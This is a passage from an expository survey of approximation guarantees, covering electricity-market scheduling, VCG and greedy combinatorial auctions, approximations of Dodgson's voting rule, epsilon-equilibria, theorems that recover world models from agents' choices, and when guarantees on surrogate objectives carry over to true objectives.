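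Sioshansi and his coauthors also solved the full New England problem with a newer method, branch and bound, which finds better and better schedules until it can prove that one is optimal. It found 38 schedules before the optimal one, which had a total surplus (the value of the electricity to buyers minus the cost of producing it) of $10.87 million. The table compares five of those 38 with the optimum. The profits in the table include make-whole payments, which top up the revenue of any generator that would otherwise not recover its stated costs.

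| Surplus lost | Optimality gap | Average change in a generator's profit, per MWh | Largest change, per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130,141 | 1.2% | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| $13,987 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| $6,768 | 0.06% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| $111 | 0.001% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| $0.09 | under 0.000001% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

On average, the schedule that lost $111 changed profits by more than six times as much as the one that lost $13,987. Even the schedule that lost nine cents changed the electricity price by 1.4% in at least one hour.

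The simplified problem also included two generators with identical offers. The optimal schedule treated them the same. Before reaching the optimum, branch and bound found five other schedules within 0.005% of it, and each treated the two generators differently. Without make-whole payments, one generator lost about $91 per MWh while the other broke even.

Sioshansi and Tignor's *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* tests whether these differences cancel out over time by simulating a year of the New England market with four limits on the optimality gap. One generator earned $8.1 million with exact schedules, $7.3 million when the permitted gap was 1%, $13.9 million at 0.01% and $9.2 million at 0.0001%. Another earned $234,000 less on a single day than under the exact schedule, although its output was only 1% lower. The price in one hour was $60 per MWh instead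 of $502.

Generators flexible enough to run only at peak times were especially exposed, while 105 of the 276 had the same schedule in all four cases. Sioshansi and Tignor used offers from one February day for the whole year, so their figures illustrate the effect but are not estimates of what any generator actually earned.

An owner whose profit depends on such details may try to influence them by misstating a generator's costs or limits. The operator would then optimize with false data, and a small optimality gap would no longer mean that the real cost was close to the minimum.

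### Prices that don't depend on the schedule

Even exact optimization doesn't guarantee that similar generators earn similar profits. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, give an example in which demand is just above 225 MWh. Five generators can produce up to 25 MWh each at a cost of $10 per MWh. Another five cost $15 per MWh, but each must produce either exactly 25 MWh or nothing. Five more can produce up to 25 MWh each at a cost of $25 per MWh.

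An optimal schedule uses all the $10 generators, four of the five $15 generators and a tiny amount from a $25 generator. Under the usual pricing rule, that tiny amount sets the price at $25. The four $15 generators therefore make $250 each, and the fifth makes nothing. The total cost is the same whichever $15 generator the operator leaves out.

The result changes if the operator calculates prices from a relaxed problem in which generators can be partly on. The cheapest way to produce slightly more than 225 MWh is then to switch on a small fraction of the fifth $15 generator, so the price is $15. All five $15 generators make zero profit, whether or not they run.

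Eldridge and his coauthors prove a general bound for prices that come from such a relaxation. Add up the absolute changes in every generator's profit and in consumers' surplus when the operator uses a near-optimal schedule instead of an optimal one. The total is at most

2 · (schedule cost − optimal cost) + 4 · (optimal cost − relaxed cost).

The proof relies on these prices being the same for every schedule, so each generator's highest possible profit at those prices is also the same. A generator's actual profit falls short of this maximum if the schedule gives it a less profitable output, but the sum of these shortfalls is small when both cost differences are small.

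In four test cases based on PJM, a large US power market, each with about 1,000 generators, the average redistribution was 0.80% of total cost under the usual pricing rule and 0.01% with prices from a tight relaxation. On a smaller test system, it fell from 10.1% to 0.12%. The choice between schedules had far less effect on anyone's income under the new prices, even though the schedules were no closer to optimal than before.

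### Why exact optimization makes bidders truthful

Payments are also central to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It is a way to run a combinatorial auction, in which people bid for bundles of items. Let vᵢ(a) be bidder i's true value for an allocation a, and let bⱼ(a) be the value that bidder j reports. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges bidder i

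hᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(a),

where hᵢ is the highest total that the others could have had without bidder i. The payment is therefore the loss that bidder i causes the others. Subtracting it from bidder i's value gives a net benefit of

vᵢ(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(a) − hᵢ.

Bidder i can't affect hᵢ, so its best allocation is the one that maximizes the sum of the first two terms. If bidder i reports truthfully, this sum is the total that the auctioneer maximizes. The auctioneer then picks bidder i's best allocation, and no lie can improve on it, whatever the others report.

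Exact VCG is rarely practical with many items. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen point out in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2019) that with 20 items, each bidder would have to report about a million values, one for every bundle. Even when bids are simple, finding the best allocation can be NP-hard.

Suppose the auctioneer instead uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly accepts the highest bid that can still be filled. There are two items, X and Y. Ada wants both and values the pair at €11. Ben wants only X and Carla wants only Y, and each would pay up to €10. If everyone bids truthfully, the algorithm gives both items to Ada for a total value of €11, while giving X to Ben and Y to Carla would yield €20. With two items, the algorithm always achieves at least half of the optimum, because an accepted bid can block at most two bids from the best allocation, and neither is higher than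 the accepted bid.

Ben gets nothing and pays nothing. If he bids €12 instead, the greedy algorithm accepts his bid first, which blocks Ada's, and then accepts Carla's. Without Ben, the others could have had €11. They now have €10, so he pays €1 under the VCG formula. The item is worth €10 to him, so he gains €9 by lying.

His lie also raises the total value from €11 to €20. Under VCG payments, a lie benefits a bidder only if it raises the sum of the bidder's true value and the others' reported values. But lying is risky, because Ben would have paid €11 for an item worth €10 if Carla had bid nothing. To choose his best bid, he now has to guess the other bids, which VCG was supposed to make unnecessary. If bidders guess badly, the guarantee of half the optimum holds only for the values they report.

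Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, prove that this problem is almost universal. They call a mechanism reasonable if an item that only one bidder values always goes to that bidder. They show that a combinatorial auction that uses VCG payments with a non-optimal allocation algorithm can't be both reasonable and truthful, however small the optimality gap. A similar result holds for a wide class of cost-minimization problems.

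### How to keep bidders truthful

One remedy is a maximal-in-range mechanism, which optimizes exactly over a smaller set of allocations. The auctioneer fixes this set before seeing any bids, so the earlier argument for truthfulness still holds, with every maximum taken over the set. For example, the auctioneer could sell X and Y only as a pair. This mechanism is truthful but not reasonable in Nisan and Ronen's sense, because if Ada were absent, either Ben or Carla would get both items, including one that only the other wanted.

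For identical items, a cleverer restriction guarantees at least half of the optimum. Suppose ten bidders compete for 10,000 items, and extra items never make a bidder worse off. The auctioneer divides the items into 100 bundles of 100 and finds the best way to distribute whole bundles, which a computer can do quickly.

In the best allocation without the restriction, the bidder with the most items, L, gets at least 1,000. If L accounts for at least half of the total value, giving everything to L achieves at least half. Otherwise, the other nine account for more than half, and they keep at least that much value if each one's items are rounded up to whole bundles. This takes at most 99 extra items per bidder, or 891 in all, which L can supply. Both allocations use only whole bundles, so the best allocation of whole bundles also achieves at least half of the total value.

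Shahar Dobzinski and Noam Nisan, who developed this mechanism in 2007, also proved that no fast maximal-in-range mechanism can guarantee any fixed amount more than half the optimum. Algorithms that ignore bidders' incentives can get as close to the optimum as desired. The restriction to whole bundles therefore keeps bidders truthful but considerably weakens the guarantee.

Another remedy is to keep the greedy algorithm and change the payments. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* (Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham) shows that VCG payments don't make its greedy auction truthful, but that other payments do when each bidder wants only one particular bundle. Raising a bid must never turn a winning bid into a losing one, and each winner must pay the lowest bid that would still have won. This price depends only on the other bids, so a truthful bidder wins whenever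 the bundle is worth more to them than the price.

With these payments, Ben no longer gains from bidding €12, because outbidding Ada would mean paying €11 for an item worth €10. Truthful bidding again gives both items to Ada, so the new payments restore truthfulness without improving the allocation.

Lehmann and his coauthors instead rank bids by their amount divided by the square root of the number of items they cover. Ada's bid then counts as about 7.8, so Ben and Carla win, and the total is €20. Each pays nothing, because once the greedy algorithm has accepted one of their bids, Ada can't win and the other could win with any positive bid. Exact VCG would choose the same allocation but charge each of them €1.

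Nisan and Ronen propose a third approach, which lets bidders help improve the allocation. Ben could truthfully bid €10 and also ask the auctioneer to try the algorithm with his bid set to €12. The auctioneer would run it both ways and keep the allocation with the higher total according to the original bids. Ben would get X for €1, just as he did by lying. He would still have a reason to lie if he knew of an improvement that he couldn't suggest in this way.

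### Approximating a voting rule

In 1876 Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed a way to choose a winner when no candidate beats every other in a head-to-head vote. A candidate's Dodgson score is the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates on voters' ballots needed for that candidate to beat every other. The candidate with the lowest score wins, but computing the score is NP-hard.

Suppose 27 voters rank three candidates. Ten rank them Kim, Lee, Max; nine rank them Lee, Max, Kim; and eight rank them Max, Kim, Lee. Kim beats Lee by 18 to 9, Lee beats Max by 19 to 8, and Max beats Kim by 17 to 10. A majority is 14, so Kim needs four more voters to prefer her to Max. One swap in each of those four voters' rankings is enough, so her score is 4. By the same reasoning, Lee's score is 5 and Max's is 6. Kim has the lowest score, so she wins.

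An approximation algorithm with ratio 2 may report anything from the true score to twice that score. If it reports 8 for Kim, 10 for Lee and 6 for Max, Max wins with the lowest score. Other permitted reports would make Kim or Lee the winner, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any of the three. But if one candidate beats all the others, that candidate's true score is 0, so the reported score must also be 0, while every other candidate's reported score is above 0. Every approximation with a finite ratio therefore elects that candidate.

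An approximation of Dodgson's rule is in effect a new voting rule, and Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues argued that it should be judged as one. In work first published in 2010, they considered properties such as monotonicity, which means that a winner can't lose because some voters rank them higher.

Dodgson's own rule isn't monotonic, meaning that a winner can lose because a voter ranks them higher. Suppose a ballot ranks Lee first, Kim second and Max third. Max needs two swaps to pass Lee on this ballot, but only one if the voter moves Kim to the top. In elections with more candidates, moving the winner up like this can lower a rival's score below the winner's, and the candidate with the lowest score wins.

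Caragiannis and colleagues found a monotonic rule that approximates the Dodgson score within a factor of 2, and proved that no monotonic rule can do better. Computing this rule can take exponential time. They also found a fast monotonic rule with a ratio proportional to log m, where m is the number of candidates. No fast algorithm can have a ratio that grows more slowly unless P = NP.

Homogeneity, which means that duplicating every ballot the same number of times doesn't change the result, requires a looser approximation. Dodgson's rule lacks this property too, and the best possible ratio for a rule that has it grows in proportion to m log m. A worse approximation of the score can be a better voting rule, because giving up exact optimization can add a desirable property to these elections, whereas it removed one from the auctions.

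### Games with almost no reason to deviate

In a game, each player tries to maximize their own payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, and in an ε-equilibrium no player can gain more than ε by doing so. Suppose two players each choose whether to help the other. Each gets 1 if the other helps, plus 0.01 for refusing to help. Refusing always raises a player's own payoff by 0.01, so in the only Nash equilibrium, both refuse and each gets 0.01.

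If both players help, each gets 1 and could get 1.01 by refusing, so this is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. Each player is within 1% of the best payoff they could get, given what the other does, but in the exact equilibrium both refuse.

Small tolerances can matter even more when players meet repeatedly. Suppose both players get 3 in each round if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over 100 rounds, both players defect every time in every exact equilibrium. But suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. The most either can gain by deviating is 2, by defecting in the last round, which averages 0.02 per round. So players who ignore gains that small can cooperate throughout. In 1980 Roy Radner used this idea to explain how competing firms could keep prices high over a long but finite period.

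Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis compared approximate and exact equilibria in work first published in 2007. Payoffs change continuously with the probabilities in players' strategies, so strategies close enough to an exact equilibrium always form an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. But an ε-equilibrium can be far from every exact equilibrium. In some three-player games, this can happen even when ε is less than 1/2^(2^(cn)), where n measures the size of the game and c is a positive constant.

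An ε-equilibrium is easy to check by calculating each player's best deviation. Finding how players behave in an exact equilibrium seems much harder. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that with three or more players, even estimating the probability of a single action to within a fixed error below 1/2 is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of integers is at most a given number. When they wrote, nobody knew whether that problem was even in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check.

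### Is 63% good enough?

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen defend approximation ratios against the complaint that a guarantee of 63% wastes the other 37%. They argue that nobody can run the optimal auction when there are more than a few items, so the choice is between practical auctions with a good guarantee and those without one. The guarantee is also for the worst case, and an auction that guarantees 50% might well reach 90% in typical cases. If no better guarantee is possible, 63% may be a good result. They also care less about the number than about what researchers learn from looking for it, such as which features make an auction work well and how far a simple auction falls short of the optimal one.

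This convincingly answers the complaint about the missing 37%. Their approach can also deal with untruthful bidding, because the designer first decides which mechanisms are acceptable and then looks for the one with the best ratio. If only truthful mechanisms are acceptable, the chosen design will be truthful whatever its ratio. Caragiannis and colleagues' results on monotonic voting rules have the same form.

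The defense helps less with power markets. Their schedules often already reach more than 99.9% of the optimum, and better typical performance wouldn't determine which of several almost equally cheap schedules to use or which owners should profit. A designer could still follow the same approach by accepting only pricing rules that limit how much the choice of schedule affects profits, as the relaxation in Eldridge and colleagues' study does.

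The defense also does not make an ε-equilibrium a reliable prediction of behavior. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen discuss objectives such as revenue and total welfare, where a fraction of the optimum has a clear meaning. In the helping game, mutual help achieves 100 times the total payoff of the exact equilibrium, but the players will still refuse to help if an extra 0.01 matters enough to them.

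## What does a guarantee over many goals reveal about an agent?

The greedy algorithm's guarantee for choosing sites holds on every instance, but the algorithm's input must specify which people each site would serve. An agent that acts in the world often gets a goal without a description of what its actions will do. If it still does well on many goals, it must already have some information about the effects of its actions, and we can recover that information from its choices.

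Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent has a constant-factor guarantee on every goal in a large family, its policy approximately determines the probability that each action leads from any given state to any other. They call a set of such approximate probabilities a world model.

### Environments, goals and depth

The environment has finitely many states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with some fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

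A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. The agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences, and the goal's depth is that of the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

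The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far, and returns one action. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. The approximation ratio is therefore 1 − δ, and δ = 1/e gives the familiar 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

### Finding where the choice switches

Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability p each time. We want to learn p without watching the robot push anything. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

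- turn left, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times;
- turn right, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than k times.

The turn doesn't affect the door, but it commits the robot to one alternative. There is no deadline, so the robot can always return to the door for another push. If X is the number of times the door opens in 50 pushes, the robot's best chance of success is therefore P(X ≤ k) after turning left and P(X > k) after turning right. Each push adds two simple goals to the sequence (push the door, get the stated result), and the turn adds one, so the depth is 101.

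We now ask about every k from 0 to 50 and look only at the robot's first move. An optimal robot switches from right to left around the median of X, which is within 1 of 50p. A robot with a weaker guarantee may switch at a different point, but that point can't be far from the optimal one.

1. Let k* be the smallest k for which the robot turns left. Its guarantee requires P(X ≤ k*) to be at least (1 − δ) · P(X > k*). The two probabilities sum to 1, so P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).
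2. For k* − 1 the robot turned right, so by the same reasoning P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). If k* = 0, this probability is simply 1.
3. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, X is t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. Steps 1 and 2 therefore place k* within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean, 50p.
4. The standard deviation is √(50p(1 − p)). Dividing by 50 shows that k*/50 is within √(p(1 − p)/(50(1 − δ))) of p.

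In general, with P̂ as the estimate of P and n as the depth, the bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 1/e and n = 101, this bound is about 0.09. The bound is loose because it relies on the Chebyshev inequality. Exact binomial probabilities show that the robot must switch at 24, 25 or 26, so the estimate is off by at most 0.02.

Depth can make up for a poor ratio. An agent that achieves only 1% of the best success probability still reveals a P of 0.5 to within 0.09 if its guarantee extends to goals of depth about 6,300. However, the agent may know very little about rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, an optimal robot turns left for every k, just as it would if the door never opened.

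The proof needs only some of the goals in the family. For each transition probability, it uses about as many goals as there are attempts, and a binary search would find a switching point with far fewer.

### Why one objective reveals so little

Suppose we know only that the robot has a 63% guarantee on the goal with k = 10, and that it turns right. We can then conclude that p is at least about 0.2 but nothing more, even though the ratio and depth are the same as before. The estimate improved earlier because each goal put a different constraint on p, while a guarantee on a single fixed objective gives only one constraint.

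What a guarantee reveals depends on which goals it covers as well as how many. An optimal gambler who can bet for or against rain will bet on rain whether its probability is 60% or 90%, so the bet doesn't show which is right. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that this ambiguity can remain even if we see an agent's optimal bets on every possible sequence of future observations. We can reduce it by offering the agent a choice between betting on rain and entering a lottery, and varying the lottery's known chance of winning, for example from 5% to 15% and so on up to 95%. The point at which the agent switches from rain to the lottery shows roughly how likely rain is.

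Like the simple bets, one-step goals reveal how actions compare but not how likely each is to work. If an optimal agent has to open a door at the next step and presses button A instead of button B, then A is at least as likely to work, but the chances could be 90% and 80%, or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even knowing a policy is optimal for every one-step goal does not let us bound any transition probability. Their proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal for one-step goals, whatever those effects are.

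### Extracting models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with these estimates. The extraction algorithm was given only the agents' choices.

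The algorithm used simpler goals than the proof, in which the agent chooses between aiming for a run of successes and aiming for a run of failures. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.2 on each try. An optimal agent would aim for seven failures in a row (probability 0.21) over one success, but for one success over eight failures in a row (0.17). Someone who sees only these two choices can work out that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.188 and 0.203.

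| Steps of experience | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Going beyond depth 50 barely helped, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. More experience reduced that error.

Every agent also did as badly as possible on some goals (δ = 1), so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The extraction still worked because the agents did well on average. Nayebi has since proved that good average performance over a suitable set of goals is enough to bound the average error, even if the agent chooses at random between actions.

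These agents had explicit world models from the start. The experiment shows that an agent's choices alone are enough to recover such a model, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one. The theorem does cover those agents, provided that they satisfy the guarantee.

### Random choices and hidden states

The main theorem assumes a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends it to randomized policies, but only for δ below 1/2. A simple strategy shows why the proof needs this limit. The robot could flip a coin to decide which way to turn, then do its best to complete the alternative that turn commits it to. Its chance of success is the average of P(X ≤ k) and P(X > k), which is always 1/2. It therefore achieves at least half of the best possible probability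 for every k, even though its choices carry no information about the door.

Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent sees the current state, so the theorem covers even a robot that can't see anything. This is plausible because a blind robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary. Without a deadline, this is as good as any other way of getting there. The robot needs to know p only for its first move.

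The result also depends on defining the goals by the true state of the environment, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the robot observes, and everything looked the same to it, an optimal robot wouldn't need to know anything about the environment. The theorem might also be false if the robot were penalized for taking longer. So although the extension is correct, we can infer little from it about what agents with limited senses learn in practice.

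Cifuentes also has a result for the simpler goals, which have one run of successes and one run of failures. For deterministic policies, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

### Can the guarantee hold at every depth?

A small shortfall can grow when an agent repeats a task. If a robot achieves 99% of the best success probability on one delivery and handles every delivery the same way, it achieves just under 63% (0.99⁴⁶) of the best success probability for 46 deliveries in a row. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to prove that a deterministic Markovian policy, which depends only on the goal and the current state, cannot have a uniform guarantee at all depths unless it is optimal.

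This result need not hold for agents with memory. A Markovian policy can't turn left at a junction on the first visit and right on the second, because the state is the same both times. An agent that remembers its history could be optimal for every goal except one, achieve 99% of the optimum on that one, and so have a 99% guarantee at every depth. Richens and colleagues allow their agents this kind of memory, so the theorem of Lu and colleagues doesn't contradict theirs. It is still a good reason to doubt that real agents, which make similar mistakes each time they repeat a task, will stay within a fixed ratio of the optimum as goals get longer.

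Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. Their goals ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes in m attempts and exactly r + 1. An optimal agent prefers r + 1 when P is above (r + 1)/(m + 1), so its choices locate P between two neighboring values on an evenly spaced grid. If the agent has a ratio of 1 − δ on all these goals, with δ < 1/2, the error is at most

1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

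The second term doesn't shrink as the number of attempts grows. It is small for an almost optimal agent, but at δ = 1/e and P = 0.5 it is 0.35. The table gives the error bounds from all three papers for P = 0.5 and 50 attempts.

| Result | Policies covered | Error bound at a ratio of 99% | Error bound at a ratio of 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | deterministic | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Cifuentes | deterministic or random | 0.11 | 0.17 |
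| Lu and colleagues | deterministic, certified transitions only | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The algorithm of Lu and colleagues certifies a transition by comparing the agent's choices with the true probability, or with a good estimate of it. The procedure therefore tests what the agent knows, but can't discover a probability that nobody has measured. Lu and colleagues argue that some outside check is unavoidable, because if an agent does badly on a set of goals, they can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior would have been nearly optimal. Someone who assumed that the agent was competent might then recover the false model.

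A maze with 625 cells had a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent usually took a near-optimal route to the key and then the door, but it often got stuck in loops when asked to write on the paper. An agent can therefore be reliable in one part of an environment and not in another, which a single worst-case ratio would not show. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) also derives a partial world model from competence across a distribution of tasks, and its model describes what an agent's high-level actions do.

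### What the agent has to remember

We can learn something about an agent's memory from a guarantee over several environments. Suppose a delivery robot works in two buildings without being told which one it is in. The buildings have identical-looking hallways, each with two elevators, but only the left elevator works in one building and only the right one works in the other. The robot loses at least 10 points if it takes the wrong elevator, and every policy close to optimal reaches the hallway at least 80% of the time.

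If the robot's expected score is within 1 point of the best possible in each building, it can take the wrong elevator on at most 1/8 of its visits to the hallway, since 0.8 × 1/8 × 10 = 1. It must therefore go left at least 7/8 of the time in one building and at most 1/8 in the other. The hallway looks the same in both buildings, so the difference must come from the robot's memory of what happened earlier.

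Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove the general theorem in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* In this example, the theorem implies that some fact about the robot's memory is at least 75 percentage points more likely in one building than in the other. Like the margin condition for choosing sites, the theorem requires the permitted loss to be small compared with the loss from choosing wrongly. If the robot were allowed to lose 4 points in each building, it could pick an elevator by flipping a coin and remember nothing.

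The robot needs to remember only what affects its decision. If the buildings also had different heating systems, it could ignore the difference. To show that memory contains an approximate model of what the agent's actions do, Yamin and colleagues also assume that one can predict the values of many additional goals from the memory.

An agent can also need knowledge to handle changes to its environment that it wouldn't need to pursue many goals in a fixed one. For example, a robot may know exactly how often a warning light and a lock change together, but not which controls the other, and still plan well until someone disconnects the light. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that does well under a sufficiently wide range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

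### Knowing the world model without knowing the agent

In the world-model theorem, Richens and colleagues take the agent's goals as given and use them, along with its policy, to recover a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from the policy and the model and tries to infer the goal. The theorem therefore doesn't show what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal, or whether it would still follow instructions outside the family of goals in the guarantee.

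The theorem also doesn't determine how the agent carries out a goal. Cifuentes describes an environment with five positions in a row, in which moving outward from either end leads back to the center. Starting from an end, one policy walks to the center step by step, while another takes the shortcut. Both eventually reach it with probability 1, so their success ratios are the same and a guarantee on this goal can't distinguish them. In the door example, the robot could go anywhere in the building between pushes. Neither the 63% guarantee nor perfect success on every goal in the family would rule out routes that disturb people.

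Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes information about the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. They also show that if we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the same method recovers the agent's beliefs about the environment, whether or not they are accurate.

One suggested use of extracted models is to help people check whether an agent's plans are safe, especially when the agent understands its environment better than they do. An overseer could use such a model to estimate the consequences of a proposed action. To predict which action the agent will propose, the overseer would also need to know the agent's goal and how it chooses among plans that achieve that goal equally well.

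## When does a guarantee on a surrogate carry over to the true objective?

Designers often give an algorithm a surrogate objective because the true objective is too slow to compute, too expensive to measure or too hard to optimize. Any approximation guarantee then applies only to the surrogate.

The guarantee carries over if the two objectives stay within constant factors of each other. Let f be the true objective and g the surrogate, and suppose there are positive numbers a and b such that, for every feasible choice S,

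a · f(S) ≤ g(S) ≤ b · f(S).

Then any α-approximate solution for g is an (αa/b)-approximate solution for f. In the proof, S is the algorithm's output and O is an optimal solution for f.

1. By the right-hand inequality, f(S) ≥ g(S)/b.
2. The surrogate's maximum is at least g(O), so the guarantee gives g(S) ≥ α · g(O).
3. By the left-hand inequality, g(O) ≥ a · f(O).
4. Combining these gives f(S) ≥ (αa/b) · f(O).

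If the surrogate is always within 10% of the true objective, a/b is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, so a 63% guarantee on the surrogate becomes a 52% guarantee on the true objective.

The proof needs the right-hand inequality only at the algorithm's output and the left-hand one only at the true optimum. The surrogate can be badly wrong about every other choice, as long as it doesn't overestimate the output or underestimate the optimum. But the optimum isn't known in advance, and the output depends on the surrogate's errors because optimization favors choices the surrogate overestimates. The usual condition therefore covers every choice.

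Even when the ratio carries over, an agent that optimizes the surrogate may behave differently from one that optimizes the true objective. In the four-site example, a surrogate with errors of up to 5% could score {A, B} at 11.4 and {C, D} at 11.55, when their true values are 12 and 11. An exact optimizer of this surrogate would open C and D. It would meet its guarantee of 0.95/1.05, or about 90%, without opening either site in the best pair.

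### Choosing which role models to reveal

*Revealing Positive and Negative Role Models to Help People Make Good Decisions* (Blum, Naggita and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind. In its main example, students imitate people they know without knowing which of them are good role models. For a limited number of these people, a school can reveal whether each is a positive or negative role model. A student who learns of a positive role model imitates that person. Otherwise, the student picks at random from the people they know whom the school hasn't revealed to be negative. The school wants to maximize the expected number of students who imitate a positive role model.

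Revealing negative role models can have increasing returns. A student who knows one positive and two negative role models starts with a 1/3 chance of choosing well. Revealing one negative raises this to 1/2, and revealing the other raises it to 1, so the second reveal adds three times as much as the first. The objective is therefore not submodular, and the greedy algorithm's ratio can fall below 2/(√n + 2), where n is the number of students. For 10,000 students, that bound is about 2%.

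Blum and colleagues' surrogate counts each revealed negative role model as adding only as much as the first. For the student in the example, the second reveal counts as 1/6 instead of 1/2. The surrogate is submodular and never exceeds the true gain. If no student knows more than c negative role models, the true gain is at most c times the surrogate gain. So a = 1/c and b = 1, and greedy on the surrogate achieves at least (1 − 1/e)/c of the best possible gain, which is 32% for c = 2 and 13% for c = 5. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) places this result among methods for helping people improve, including when an AI system makes decisions about them.

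The guarantee applies to the gain over revealing nothing, which is a sensible baseline. A student with at least one positive and at most c negative role models already chooses well with probability at least 1/(c + 1), so a school that revealed nothing could claim a constant-factor guarantee on the total.

We can infer little from the guarantee about who benefits. Suppose the school can reveal two people. Thirty students all know the same two negative role models, and each also knows a different positive one. Revealing both negatives gains 30 × 2/3 = 20. There are also two groups of 31 students. Each group shares one negative role model, and each student's second negative is someone no other student knows. Revealing a group's shared negative gains 31/6, slightly more than the 30/6 gained by revealing just one of the thirty students' negatives. Greedy on the surrogate therefore reveals the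 two groups' shared negatives and gains 10.3, about half of the optimum. Each of those 62 students gains 1/6, and the 30 whom the best plan would have helped gain nothing.

In experiments on graphs built from four real datasets, Blum and colleagues found that running the greedy algorithm on the true objective often achieved the largest possible welfare when students knew many role models. The surrogate's advantage is in the guarantees one can prove.

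Without a two-sided bound, a guarantee on a surrogate may imply nothing about the true objective. This includes guarantees on volume removal, a surrogate that some reward-learning systems use to choose questions. A guarantee may fail to carry over even when the surrogate's optimal solutions give optimal solutions to the original problem. Li, Shekhovtsov and Huber (2016), in *Complexity of Discrete Energy Minimization Problems*, study problems in which a computer labels every pixel of an image to minimize a total penalty. One can translate any such problem into a special type, the Potts model, that has a 2-approximation. But Li and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm guarantees any constant factor for the general problem unless P = NP, so the translation can't preserve approximation ratios. They use a stricter kind of translation, in which a ratio of r on the new problem implies a ratio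 of at most 1 + q(r − 1) on the original for some constant q.

### Small errors can make a surrogate too hard to optimize

The transfer result assumes that an α-approximate solution for the surrogate is available. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (Horel and Singer, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail even when the surrogate is very accurate. The paper studies surrogates F that satisfy (1 − ε) · f(S) ≤ F(S) ≤ (1 + ε) · f(S) on every set S, where f is monotone and submodular. An algorithm with ratio α for F would have ratio α(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) for f. But F may not be submodular, so the usual proof of the greedy algorithm's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

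In an example adapted from theirs, the budget allows a choice of up to 1,000 items. Fifty items are worth 2 points each, 950 are worth 1 point each, and thousands more are worth 0.001 points each, so the best set scores 1,050. The surrogate is exact except when a set contains all fifty 2-point items and exactly one 1-point item, in which case it doesn't count the 1-point item. The error is then 1 point in at least 101, or less than 1%.

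Greedy picks the fifty 2-point items first. Adding a 1-point item then appears to add nothing, while a 0.001-point item appears to add 0.001, so greedy picks the 0.001-point item. The same comparison recurs at each step, and greedy uses its remaining 950 picks on nearly worthless items. It ends with about 101 points, less than 10% of the optimum. Picking the items with the highest individual scores would have found the best set.

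For other surrogates, no practical algorithm works. Suppose there are a million items, of which 100,000 form a hidden set H, and the budget is 100,000 items. The true objective gives one point for each chosen item, but it counts at most 9,000 items from outside H. With exact scores, greedy reaches the maximum of 100,000, because once it has chosen 9,000 items from outside H, only items in H add points.

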